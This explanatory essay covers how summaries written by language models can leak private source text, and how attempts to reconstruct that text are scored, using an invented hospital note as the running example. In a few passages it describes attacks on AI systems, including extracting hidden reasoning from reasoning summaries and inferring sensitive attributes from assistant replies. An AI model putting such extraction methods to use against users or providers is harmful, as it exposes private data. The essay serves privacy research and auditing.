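# Recovering original text from AI-generated summaries: how private content leaks and how reconstruction is measured

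## What a summary is and how it can expose its source

A text summary is a shorter version of a text that gives readers the main points. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write summaries of medical notes, court files, meetings and chat logs. Many people who receive these summaries may not see the original, in which case the summary also serves to keep the rest of the text private. A hospital, for example, keeps the full record and shares the summary, assuming that the summary reveals little private information.

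Researchers have tested that assumption in two ways. Some count the private details that remain in the summary. Others have a second language model approximate the original from the summary, then try to measure how much of the result was recovered rather than guessed correctly. Here, the *source text* is the document or conversation that was summarized. An *adversary* is anyone, such as a curious colleague, who sees the summary and tries to learn what the source text contained. A *reconstruction* is the adversary's estimate of the source text.

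An invented hospital note will serve as the running example:

> **Source:** Maria Lopez, 42, was admitted on Tuesday with chest pain after stopping her lithium.
>
> **Summary:** A woman in her forties was admitted with chest pain after stopping a psychiatric drug.

The summary omits the name and the day. It replaces the exact age with a decade and the drug with a class of drugs, but it keeps the symptom and the order of events. It also adds the word "woman", which isn't in the source. The summariser must have inferred it from "Maria" and "her".

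### Copied sentences and new wording

Summaries come in two basic kinds, which Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization*, define by how the output comes about. An *extractive* summariser picks sentences out of the source and copies them. Formally, it takes a document of $n$ sentences, labels each one 1 (keep) or 0 (drop), and outputs the $m$ sentences labelled 1, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. An *abstractive* summariser writes new sentences, one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the source $D$ and the words it has written so far:

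$$p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, D)$$

Developers train such a model on pairs of documents and summaries, adjusting it to make the words of the example summaries as probable as possible. Hybrid systems first extract key passages or keywords, then use them to guide the writing.

The survey illustrates the difference with a news story about Nik Wallenda, a high-wire performer who planned to walk on top of a moving observation wheel in Florida. The extractive summary copies three sentences from the article word for word. The abstractive summary has its own sentences but keeps Wallenda's age, the date of the stunt, the height of the wheel and the 20 minutes that a full turn takes, some of it in phrases very close to the article's, so new wording is weak evidence that the details have been removed. The example also has a human-written summary, which dates the death of Wallenda's great-grandfather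 to 1978. The article as printed does not give that year, so the summary's writer knew it from elsewhere. A correct detail in a summary or a reconstruction therefore need not have come from the source, which complicates nearly every measurement of recovery.

An extractive summary gives the reader each selected sentence in full, so an extractive summary of the one-sentence Lopez note could only be the note itself. The leak is less obvious in abstractive summaries, which are what people usually get when they ask a chatbot to summarise something. The formula shows why they can leak: every word depends on $D$, since a summary that was the same for every source would be useless. If Maria Lopez had come in with a broken wrist, "chest pain" would have been a very unlikely output. An adversary uses that dependence to work backwards from the words in the summary to the sources that would have made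 them likely.

Leakage through summaries differs from two better-known privacy problems, training-data extraction and embedding inversion. Training-data extraction, which *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) addresses, recovers text that a model memorised during training. A summary instead exposes a document that the model received only when somebody asked for the summary. Embedding inversion, which *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) distinguishes from attacks on generated text, starts from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning inside a system. An adversary working from a summary has only ordinary sentences.

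### Summaries that travel without their sources

The oldest cases come from medicine and law. Physicians share anonymised patient summaries for research, and researchers use them to match patients to clinical trials. Courts and legal databases publish anonymised opinions for scholars. *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?* (Hughes, Ma and Aletras, 2024) describes these practices as background to its tests of medical and legal summaries, and notes that the UK's judiciary has approved language models for summarising case reports. Summaries are shared instead of full records because privacy laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in the European Union restrict the sharing of names, addresses and other identifying details.

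Meeting notes are more casual and may be more common. They go to people who missed the meeting, including some a speaker would not have told. There is less evidence about them. Hughes and colleagues cite one earlier study, by Mireshghallah and colleagues in 2024, which tested whether models reveal individuals' secrets when summarising a discussion.

Companies also publish statistics on how people use chatbots. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a programme in which the company let three outside research groups study samples of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The researchers saw only categories, percentages and Claude's short descriptions of each group of similar conversations, not the conversations themselves. Anthropic then published what the researchers had seen.

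The last setting differs in that the secret belongs to the company that runs the model. Many current models write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the large developers hide it. OpenAI offers customers an optional summary instead, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, no setting returns the original, and customers using the company's newer models see the summary only if they ask for it. One motive for hiding the reasoning is commercial, since a competitor could use it to train its own model. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) tests whether the summaries prevent that.

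### What the adversary sees and knows

Security researchers call their assumptions about an attacker a *threat model*. Any figure for how much a summary leaks is valid only under a particular threat model, and the studies of summaries assume quite different attackers.

The mildest adversary only reads the text. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, call such a reader honest-but-curious, meaning someone who received the text in the ordinary way, did nothing to provoke a revealing answer, and draws conclusions from general knowledge. The adversary in the reasoning study does not see the source either, but is a paying customer who has the original question and the final answer as well as the summary, and who can run other models to practise on.

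Then comes *side information*, meaning whatever the adversary knows apart from the summary. Probability theory gives it an exact place. For a source $D$ and a summary $S$,

$$p(D \mid S) \propto p(S \mid D)\, p(D)$$

The left side is how plausible a candidate source is once the adversary has read the summary. The factor $p(D)$ is how plausible it was beforehand, and it reflects all side information, including anything the adversary's model has memorised. The summary contributes through $p(S \mid D)$. A reconstruction can be accurate because either factor was informative, and we cannot tell which from its accuracy alone.

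Published threat models differ in how much side information they grant the adversary, which is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) grants what a member of the public could reasonably obtain, such as news archives, social media, public records and other published datasets, along with the most capable AI models available and full knowledge of how the summaries were produced. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) assumes an acquaintance who knows a person's age, gender and some symptoms, perhaps from a friend, and wants to learn from published summaries which of a list of possible diseases the person has. For medical summaries, *CLIOPATRA*'s assumption seems more realistic. The person most curious about Maria Lopez's admission is probably someone who knows her, and a neighbour who saw the ambulance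 has information that no public record contains.

Regulators and researchers disagree about how strong an adversary to plan for. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to consider risks that are reasonably likely and leave aside purely hypothetical ones. It suggests starting from a "motivated intruder", which Anthropic takes to mean a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any public resource to do it. Annamalai and colleagues hold that a privacy audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker who can do more than the most practical attacker could today. They differ because the regulator is setting a standard that an ordinary organisation can meet, while the researchers want to find where a system fails. The stronger assumption is favoured for published summaries, because they cannot be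 recalled and the models that adversaries use keep improving.

Two summaries of the same event can reveal more together than either does alone. Suppose the hospital also sends a pharmacist a note that reads "A 42-year-old patient stopped lithium before admission." An adversary who can tell that both summaries describe the same admission now has the exact age and drug, and lacks only the name and the day. Anthropic argues that combining its studies would not help an adversary much, because each study draws its own random sample from its own time window, but says it would reconsider if it ever ran several studies on one sample. Numbers within a single release can also be combined. If a report on 100 conversations rates 70% as low in frustration and 29% as medium, and withholds the third category because it is too small to publish, a reader can subtract to find that exactly one conversation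 was high. Anthropic does not count that as a privacy harm unless it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person.

A threat model also has to define what counts as a successful attack, and an attack can succeed without identifying anyone for certain. Anthropic gives the example of an adversary who narrows a group of conversations down to twenty real people. This does little harm if the conversations are about swimming, but it may be enough to cause harm if they are about how to end a relationship.

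### Verbatim recovery, semantic recovery and attribute inference

*Verbatim recovery* means reproducing the source's exact words. For the hospital note, this means the full sentence, including "Maria Lopez", "42", "Tuesday" and "lithium". The summary contains none of these four, so an adversary who produces them has guessed or used side information. But seven of the source's fourteen words appear in the summary in the same order ("was admitted", "with chest pain after stopping"), so anyone who submits the summary itself as a "reconstruction" gets half the words right without recovering anything.

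*Semantic recovery* means reproducing the content in other words. "Ms Lopez, who is 42, came to hospital on Tuesday because her chest hurt; she had gone off lithium" would be a complete success, though it shares few phrases with the note. A language model that has only the summary is more likely to write something like "A 45-year-old woman went to hospital with chest pain after she quit her antidepressants." This is fluent and on a similar topic, but it gets the drug wrong. Whether it counts as recovery depends on how strictly the grader checks individual facts. Some attackers don't need to recover the facts at all. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's attacker wants reasoning good enough to train another model on, whether or not it matches what the original model wrote.

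A text can leave out a word and still reveal much of its meaning. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to keep a word secret while writing a short story. One model whose secret was "violin" never used the word but described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". Similarly, a summary that replaces "lithium" with "a psychiatric drug" still reveals the type of medication.

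*Attribute inference* means working out one fact about a person, such as a diagnosis, without rebuilding the text. Suppose a neighbour knows that Maria Lopez is 42 and went to hospital this week with chest pain. The summary doesn't name her, but the neighbour recognises her from these details and concludes that she was taking a psychiatric drug and stopped. The inferred fact may not even appear in the source. A reader of the full note could infer bipolar disorder because the note mentions lithium, a standard treatment for it, while a reader of the summary could only suspect some mental illness.

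Regulators look mainly at this kind of disclosure. In draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) proposes three tests for whether data is anonymous, called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. As Anthropic applies them, the released data should contain no combination of attributes unique to one person, should not match up with information about that person held elsewhere, and should let no one draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual. None of the tests concerns the wording of the original. The Lopez summary could fail the last two if the neighbour read it, even if every attempt to reconstruct the original was wrong.

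Searching a text for forbidden words will miss much of this leakage. Huang and colleagues measured how much, using AI assistants' replies to routine requests rather than summaries. They gave an assistant a made-up user's stored history, which included records pointing to one sensitive attribute such as diabetes, and had it answer requests like a hotel booking. A separate model then read only the request and the reply and guessed the attribute. A reply that asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast never mentions diabetes, but a travel coordinator could infer it. When told to protect privacy, three of the five assistant models named the attribute outright in fewer than 1% of cases, but the guessing model's top three guesses included it in 16% to 25%. These rates count a case as a leak if any of five sampled replies gave the attribute away, so the rate for a single reply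 would be lower. Naming is also defined narrowly, by a list of terms, so a reply that mentions carrying insulin counts as a hint.

Huang and colleagues subtracted a baseline to get the 16% to 25%. To measure that baseline, they ran the same requests with the sensitive records removed from the user's history and counted how often the guesser still named the attribute. The neighbour's conclusion about Maria Lopez needs the same correction. Some people would guess that a psychiatric drug was involved knowing only that a 42-year-old woman had gone to hospital with chest pain, and only the guesses beyond those can be attributed to the summary.

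## How much of the source a summary can carry

Information theory sets a limit on what any adversary can reconstruct, whatever model they use. It measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the information needed to answer a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Let $X$ be the source text and $S$ the summary. The *entropy* of $X$ is roughly the average number of yes/no questions it takes, with the best possible questioning, to establish the exact text:

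$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

If a reader thinks Maria Lopez was equally likely to be admitted on any of seven days, the day has an entropy of $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits. The entropy is zero for a neighbour who saw the ambulance and knows the day. The *conditional entropy* $H(X \mid S)$ is the average uncertainty about the source that remains after reading the summary. The *mutual information* $I(X;S) = H(X) - H(X \mid S)$ is the average uncertainty that the summary removes, where $H(X)$ is the entropy of the source.

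Mutual information is symmetric, so learning the source would remove just as much uncertainty about the summary. It can't remove more than there was, which means that $I(X;S)$ is at most $H(S)$. That gives the limit:

$$H(X \mid S) = H(X) - I(X;S) \;\ge\; H(X) - H(S)$$

A short summary has a small $H(S)$, so it leaves most of a long source uncertain. It usually removes less uncertainty than $H(S)$, because some of its wording doesn't depend on the source. For example, the summariser of the Lopez note could have written "psychiatric medication" instead of "a psychiatric drug", and that choice reveals nothing about her.

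Could a better model squeeze more out of the summary? Only up to $I(X;S)$. Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *COSMIC*, apply to summaries a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality, by which no processing of a text can increase the information it carries about something else. A model that expands 80 words into 600 fluent ones has added words and no information about the source. An adversary with side information $K$ can do better, and the same theorem gives the ceiling for their reconstruction $R$:

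$$I(X;R) \;\le\; I(X;K) + I(X;S \mid K)$$

The first term is what the adversary already knew, and the second is what the summary adds. So, apart from lucky guesses, every correct detail in a reconstruction comes from the summary or from side information.

### The numbers for a 600-word source

In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess a text letter by letter, and his results are consistent with about one bit per character. An average English word has 4.5 letters, or 5.5 characters with the space, so it carries about 5.5 bits. A 600-word source then holds about 3,300 bits and an 80-word summary about 440. At least 2,860 bits remain unknown, which corresponds to about $10^{861}$ equally likely candidates for the source, too many for exact recovery without side information.

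Language models now allow a direct check of Shannon's figure. *LLMZip* (Valmeekam, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model's predictions can be turned into a code that uses few bits for expected words and many for surprising ones. The code's average length can't fall below the text's true entropy, so every such measurement is an upper bound. Before language models, Cover and King had obtained 1.3 bits per character by asking people to bet on the next letter. According to *Llamazip* (2025), *LLMZip* needed 0.84 bits on a document that was probably not in its model's training data. *Llamazip*, a later compressor, averaged 2.07 bits over its own test documents, so the result evidently depends heavily on the text and method. For whole words, *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) cites 4.55 bits as the best result of its time on a standard benchmark.

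The newest estimate, from Scheibner, Smith and Bialek's *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), is lower. They ran four open models over web pages, encyclopedia articles, news and poetry. Shannon had thought that the number of bits needed per character levels off after about 100 characters of context. The models' results were within his bounds at that point but kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, except in poetry. The researchers conclude that the underlying entropy of some kinds of text must be less than half a bit per character. The figure of 5.5 bits per word is therefore on the high side.

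| Estimate | Bits per character | 600-word source | 80-word summary | Minimum left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover and King | 1.3 | 4,290 bits | 572 bits | 3,718 bits |
| Shannon, rounded | 1.0 | 3,300 bits | 440 bits | 2,860 bits |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | 0.84 | 2,780 bits | 370 bits | 2,410 bits |
| Scheibner and colleagues, long texts | 0.5 | 1,650 bits | 220 bits | 1,430 bits |

The last row is extreme for a text this short, because the opening of any text costs more per character than the rest.

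The table is also based on the assumption that summaries are as predictable as their sources, which is probably wrong. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as succinctly as possible, and then compressed both versions. The rewrites were about a quarter as long but took about half as many bits, because the rewriting had removed predictable phrases such as "Therefore", so each remaining character carried about twice the information. If the same is true of medical summaries, the 80 words hold about 880 bits instead of 440. Even in the table's last row, doubling the summary's share would leave over 1,200 bits unknown.

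With side information, an adversary can recover more of the source than the summary itself carries. If the adversary's model has memorised the source, the summary only needs enough information to identify which memorised text it came from, and picking one document out of a million takes about 20 bits.

### Single facts take very few bits

An adversary who wants to know which of 47 equally likely diseases a patient has needs $\log_2 47$, or 5.6 bits, about as much information as one average word carries. An 80-word summary has room for nearly 80 facts of that size. A friend who has already narrowed the 47 diseases to four equally likely ones needs only two more bits. Picking out one person from everyone alive takes about 33 bits, or six words.

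Short summaries therefore protect the wording of a source far better than they protect any single fact in it.

Darrin and colleagues prove a result that makes this more precise. Let $C$ be any fact with a fixed list of possible values, such as a diagnosis, that can be read off the source. Their theorem puts a lower and an upper bound on $P_e$, the error rate of the best possible guesser who sees only the summary:

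$$R_C^{-1}\big(I(X;S)\big) \;\le\; P_e \;\le\; 1 - \kappa\, e^{I(X;S)}$$

Here $R_C$ is the *rate-distortion function*, the smallest number of bits that allows guesses with a given error rate. Its inverse, $R_C^{-1}$, gives the lowest error rate possible with a given number of bits. The constant $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the summary. The lower bound matters more for privacy because it guarantees that the adversary will sometimes be wrong. But guessing among 47 equally likely diseases without error takes only 5.6 bits, so the guarantee drops to zero once the summary carries that much information about anything. The upper bound doesn't show that a particular fact will leak, either. A detailed summary might leave out the diagnosis and everything that hints at it, and $\kappa$ has to be small enough to allow for that. The safety of one fact depends on what the summary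 includes, so the total amount of information in the summary is a poor guide to it.

A few bits can also seem to help more than they did, because a model can solve some problems on a second attempt without outside information. Rinberg and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on mathematics, science and programming problems that it had got wrong and a larger model had got right. Haiku attempted each problem and asked ten yes/no questions about its own solution. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model that could consult the correct answer, replied to each question with a single bit, and Haiku revised its work. Haiku then solved 23% of the school arithmetic problems, but it still solved 19% when it answered its own questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it solved 8% with Opus's answers and 6.5% without them. It solved 13% when Opus also chose the questions.

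These are solved problems rather than recovered texts, but they need the same correction that Huang and colleagues made when they subtracted a baseline. Only the improvement over the run without the ten bits should be attributed to those bits.

### Measuring real summaries in bits

Several groups have tried to measure the mutual information between sources and summaries, mostly to find out how useful the summaries are. Darrin and colleagues designed *COSMIC* for this purpose. It converts each source and summary into an embedding, fits a statistical model to the pairs, and estimates how many bits the embeddings share. Summarisers with higher scores tended to produce summaries that led to the same decisions as the full texts. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, Arda and Yener (2025) prove a theoretical limit on how well any summariser can perform at a given length relative to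 the source.

These researchers want to increase the amount of source information in a summary, which a privacy officer would want to reduce. Both aims can be met only to the extent that the useful facts differ from the private ones, and in a medical record they are often the same.

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, come closest to the hospital example. Their tests include LongHealth, a set of invented clinical reports on 20 patients. A small model reads the reports and writes a summary with a particular question in mind, and a second model answers the question from the summary alone. To estimate the mutual information, the researchers compare how probable a summary $z$ is given its own source $x$ with how probable it is on average over all $N$ documents in the collection:

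$$\hat I = \text{average of } \log \frac{p(z \mid x)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} p(z \mid x_l)}$$

A summary scores zero if it fits every document equally well and $\log N$ if it fits only its own source. No summary can score higher, because the average over the $N$ documents always includes its own source. With 20 documents, the maximum is 4.3 bits, however much the summary contains. The method therefore measures how reliably a reader could match a summary to its source within a collection, and badly understates the total information in a detailed summary.

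Matching is itself a serious privacy risk, because someone who holds a set of records could use it to work out which patient a summary describes. On LongHealth, summaries by the largest models from two of the three families tested reached the ceiling.

The same experiments suggest that shortening a summary is weak protection. The 7-billion-parameter version of the Qwen-2.5 model wrote summaries 4.6 times shorter than the 1.5-billion-parameter version did, but with 5.5 times as much information in each token (a word or piece of a word), which implies that the shorter summaries carried slightly more information in total. He and colleagues also asked for summaries of three, six or nine sentences, and the length made little difference to the mutual information or the accuracy of the answers. The ceiling may have hidden some of the difference in mutual information. The similar accuracy is not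 very surprising, because the summariser knew the question and one answer fits easily into three sentences, but someone who requests a summary of a medical record usually has a question in mind too.

### Text compressed in order to be restored

A summary is written for a reader, who doesn't expect to recover the source from it. The standard compression program zlib, by contrast, shortens a file by encoding its repetitions and can later restore the file exactly.

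*Semantic Compression With Large Language Models* (Gilbert, Sandborn and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to have a chatbot compress text and then restore it. The researchers took excerpts from ten published short stories, including "The Lottery" and "Flowers for Algernon", and had GPT-4 write its own compression prompt. The prompt called for the smallest representation from which another GPT-4 could reconstruct the text, even if no human could read it. GPT-4 then reconstructed the excerpts in a separate chat. It had reduced them by 82.5% on average, against 46.9% for zlib, but the restored stories differed substantially from the originals. The paper gives the average edit distance, the share of characters that would need changing, as 0.37 in one place and 0.51 in another. The researchers attribute most of the saving to discarded text.

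When Gilbert and colleagues worded the prompt to require lossless compression, the reduction shrank to 42%, slightly worse than zlib, and the edit distance fell to 0.19. GPT-4 reconstructed four of the ten excerpts almost exactly. All ten stories are published and several are famous, so it may have memorized parts of them.

The paper proposes two scores that combine size with fidelity. Both use the compression ratio $CR$, defined as the fraction of bytes saved. *Exact Reconstruction Effectiveness* (ERE) combines it with the edit distance $ED$:

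$$\text{ERE} = \frac{1}{\log(CR)} \times \frac{1}{ED}$$

This formula can't have produced the published scores. Zlib's edit distance is 0, so its ERE would require a division by zero, yet the paper lists it as 1 and 0.98 for two settings. For *Semantic Reconstruction Effectiveness* (SRE) the paper prints no formula, but its figures match the compression ratio multiplied by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and restored texts, divided by the highest such product:

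$$\text{SRE} = \frac{CR \times \cos(\text{original}, \text{restored})}{\text{highest value among the methods}}$$

GPT-4 with its self-written prompt gets a perfect SRE score of 1, while zlib, which restored every character, gets about 0.6. SRE may help someone who pays by the token and wants the gist, but it is a misleading measure of recovery because a method can raise its score by discarding text.

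Newer systems learn a code for compressing text. In *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to translate passages into sequences of special symbols called Z-tokens, and a second version of it to translate them back. When the target was a quarter of the original length, the restored Wikipedia text scored 99.3 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many phrases it shares with the original.

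That near-perfect score seems to come from a setting in which the decompressor received the true preceding words at every step. In a separate test, it had to build on its own output, as it would in real use, and BLEU fell to 58 for passages of 100 tokens and 38 for 500. The compression rate also supports this reading. There are about 8,000 different Z-tokens, so each can carry at most 13 bits. Each one replaced 5.1 ordinary tokens on average, which leaves less than 0.6 bits per character of the original, while *LLMZip* needed 0.84 for exact restoration. A model could manage with fewer bits if it had seen the same Wikipedia articles in training, or if it received the true preceding words, which already contain most of the text.

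Z-tokens are also useless as a summary. They come from their own vocabulary, and the same Z-token can stand for different words in different passages. One sentence can also have several valid encodings. Only the trained decompressor can turn Z-tokens into text, so a doctor or lawyer who received them would learn nothing.

Compressors and summarisers also preserve different things. Li and colleagues divided text into passages of equal length and found that the most predictable fifth received an average of 37 Z-tokens per passage, while the least predictable fifth received 60. Passages with more names and rare words also tended to receive more. A compressor has to use more bits on these words because they are hard to guess from context and the text can't be restored without them. A summary doesn't need to allow the text to be restored, so a summariser can leave out "Maria Lopez" and "Tuesday"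 without making the summary less useful to most readers.

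## Scoring recovery by shared words with BLEU, ROUGE and edit distance

Most experiments on text reconstruction count the words that the result shares with the source. Researchers borrowed the usual scores from machine translation, summarisation and question answering, where the reference is a model answer and a higher score means better work. In a privacy test the reference is the private text, and researchers read a higher score as a worse leak. Two reconstructions of the hospital note show how far wrong that reading can go:

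> **Source:** Maria Lopez, 42, was admitted on Tuesday with chest pain after stopping her lithium.
>
> **A:** Maria Gomez, 47, was admitted on Thursday with chest pain after stopping her insulin.
>
> **B:** Ms Lopez quit taking lithium and came to hospital complaining of pain in her chest.

A gets the surname, age, day and drug wrong. B omits the first name, age and day but gets the surname and drug right. Neither the surname nor the drug is in the summary, so whoever wrote B must have had side information. Perhaps a former colleague knew that Lopez took lithium, recognised her in the summary and learned from it that she had stopped. B is the worse leak for Lopez, but A scores better on every metric in this section that distinguishes them.

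### How each score works

The counts below use lower-cased text without punctuation, which gives the source and A 14 words each and B 15.

Chin-Yew Lin introduced *ROUGE* in 2004 to compare machine-written summaries with human-written ones. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of consecutive words. In general, ROUGE-N counts shared n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. If the source has $s$ n-grams, the reconstruction has $t$, and they share $m$, then

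$$\text{recall} = \frac{m}{s}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{m}{t}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2m}{s+t}$$

Precision, recall and $F_1$ all run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100. Lin's original score was recall, but papers on reconstruction mostly report $F_1$, which balances precision and recall. The ROUGE scores below are all $F_1$. In a privacy test, recall is the share of the source's wording that the adversary reproduced, and precision is the share of the reconstruction that matches the source. An adversary who wrote A has a precision of 71% but can't tell which 29% is wrong.

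A shares ten words with the source and has a ROUGE-1 of 10/14, or 0.71. The four words it misses are the four private details. B shares five words ("lopez", "lithium", "pain", "her" and "chest"), which gives 10/29, or 0.34. On ROUGE-2, A matches 7 of 13 word pairs and scores 0.54. B scores 0 because "chest pain" has become "pain in her chest" and no other pair matches.

ROUGE-1 ignores word order. In *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2026) swapped neighbouring words at regular intervals in machine-written summaries of company reports. This always lowered the ROUGE-2 score but never the ROUGE-1 score.

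*ROUGE-L* uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of this subsequence divided by the length of the source, and precision is its length divided by the length of the reconstruction. All ten of A's shared words are in the right order, so its ROUGE-L is also 0.71. B's longest common subsequence is "lopez", "pain", "her", which gives 6/29, or 0.21.

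*Token F1* comes from question answering and is almost the same as ROUGE-1. It treats both texts as unordered bags of words, and a common version first drops "a", "an" and "the". *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026), which tests attacks that recover text from embeddings, uses token F1 to measure keyword recovery.

*BLEU* is the oldest of the n-gram scores. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published it in 2002 for machine translation. It starts from precision, computed separately for runs of one, two, three and four words:

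$$p_n = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reconstruction that also occur in the source (clipped)}}{\text{all n-grams of the reconstruction}}$$

Clipping means that a repeated n-gram earns credit only as often as it occurs in the source. Without it, a reconstruction that read "her her her her" would have perfect word precision. BLEU-4 then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a *brevity penalty*, which depends on the length $c$ of the reconstruction and the length $r$ of the source:

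$$\text{BLEU-4} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

The penalty is there because precision alone would favour short outputs containing only safe words. For A it is 1, as the lengths are equal, and the score is

$$\left(\tfrac{10}{14}\cdot\tfrac{7}{13}\cdot\tfrac{5}{12}\cdot\tfrac{3}{11}\right)^{1/4} = 0.46$$

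B has no matching pair, so $p_2$ and the whole product are 0. BLEU is reported on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.

*Edit distance*, which Vladimir Levenshtein defined in 1965, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. *Mitigating Database Leakage in RAG Systems with Keyword-Grounded Fact Substitution* (2026) converts it into a similarity between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean almost verbatim copying:

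$$1 - \frac{\text{Levenshtein}(S,T)}{\max(|S|,|T|)}$$

Here $S$ is the model's output and $T$ is the sensitive text. At the word level, A needs four substitutions in 14 words, so its similarity is 0.71, and B gets 0.13. At the character level, A needs 12 changes in 82 characters, and its similarity rises to 0.85. Turning 42 into 47 takes only one character change, although the age is just as wrong as 81 would be.

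*Exact match* is 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise, so both A and B get 0. It is more useful for single values than for whole documents. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) applies it to values such as email addresses and phone numbers, where the letters and digits must match in order but spaces and hyphens are ignored.

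### Wording and facts

BLEU has a well-known defect as a measure of translation quality: it gives low scores to correct but unexpected wordings, even though a sentence can be translated well in many ways. In a privacy test, the same strictness can be deliberate. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) uses BLEU and ROUGE-L to measure how much of the original wording an attacker recovered, and adds exact-sentence accuracy as a strict test. It leaves meaning-based scores out of its main results because they can give credit for a paraphrase, which it does not count as literal leakage. It also claims that the true rate of leakage lies between its two kinds of score.

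This is reasonable for verbatim recovery, because paraphrases should score low when a court or a publisher wants to know whether somebody copied a text. But the bracket doesn't hold for facts. B scores 0 on both exact match and BLEU, even though it reveals the patient's surname and her drug.

The problem becomes more serious when researchers use the scores to judge a defence. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) does this with ROUGE-L, treating a lower score as better protection. It calls the measure suitable for detecting whether an attacker has recovered substantial parts of a prompt, including key entities and symptom descriptions. If reconstructions looked like A before a hospital installed a defence and like B afterwards, ROUGE-L would fall from 0.71 to 0.21, and the hospital would report a large improvement.

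All of these scores give each word the same weight, so "with" counts as much as "lithium". Words like "with" are far more common in ordinary prose and are easy to guess. Someone who reads the summary and knows how admission notes usually sound can supply "was admitted on" without learning anything about the patient. Scores that compare meanings or check individual facts handle this better, but they have other problems.

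### Three baselines

Is 0.71 a high score? That depends on what an adversary could get without recovering anything.

The simplest attempt is to submit the summary unchanged. Eight of its 15 words also occur in the source, so its ROUGE-1 is 16/29, or 0.55, which is more than three quarters of A's score.

The second baseline is a text on the same topic with no link to the source. For example, an invented note about another patient, "John Reed, 61, was admitted on Friday with chest pain after shovelling snow," scores 0.52.

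The third is a reconstruction that the same adversary makes without the summary. A neighbour who saw the ambulance might write "Maria Lopez, 42, went to hospital on Tuesday with chest pain." This sentence scores 0.64, higher than the summary itself. After reading the summary, the neighbour could improve it to "Maria Lopez, 42, was admitted on Tuesday with chest pain after stopping a psychiatric drug."

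| Text scored against the source | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 | Edit similarity (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.34 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.13 |
| The summary itself | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Note about another patient | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Neighbour without the summary | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Neighbour with the summary | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

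Only the difference between the last two rows, 0.19 on ROUGE-1, is due to the summary, and even that poorly reflects what the neighbour learned. It comes from four newly matched words, "was", "admitted", "after" and "stopping". The sensitive information is that Lopez had been taking a psychiatric drug, but the words "psychiatric drug" count as errors because they aren't in the source.

A summary's own score against its source varies a good deal with the prompt. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) had six language models summarise eight abstracts of papers on yeast, using seven different prompts, and compared each of the 336 summaries with its source. They were measuring faithfulness and did not attempt reconstruction. With the plainest prompt, the average over six measures (three kinds of ROUGE and three that allow some differences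 in wording) was 0.545. Asking for a "concise abstract" lowered it to 0.505, and repeating two random sentences of the source in the prompt raised it to 0.680. A reconstruction experiment therefore has to compute this baseline for the summaries it used.

Two texts about the same topic can share so many words that a high overlap score is weak evidence of recovery. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) extracts the hidden reasoning of language models and checks the method on open models, whose real reasoning is visible. The extracted text overlapped substantially with the real reasoning, but two pieces of real reasoning that a model wrote about the same question often overlapped by a similar amount. The question itself seems to account for most of the shared words. If so, ROUGE can't distinguish a recovered text from a fresh attempt at the same problem. The similar overlap does suggest that the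 extracted text is typical of the model's reasoning.

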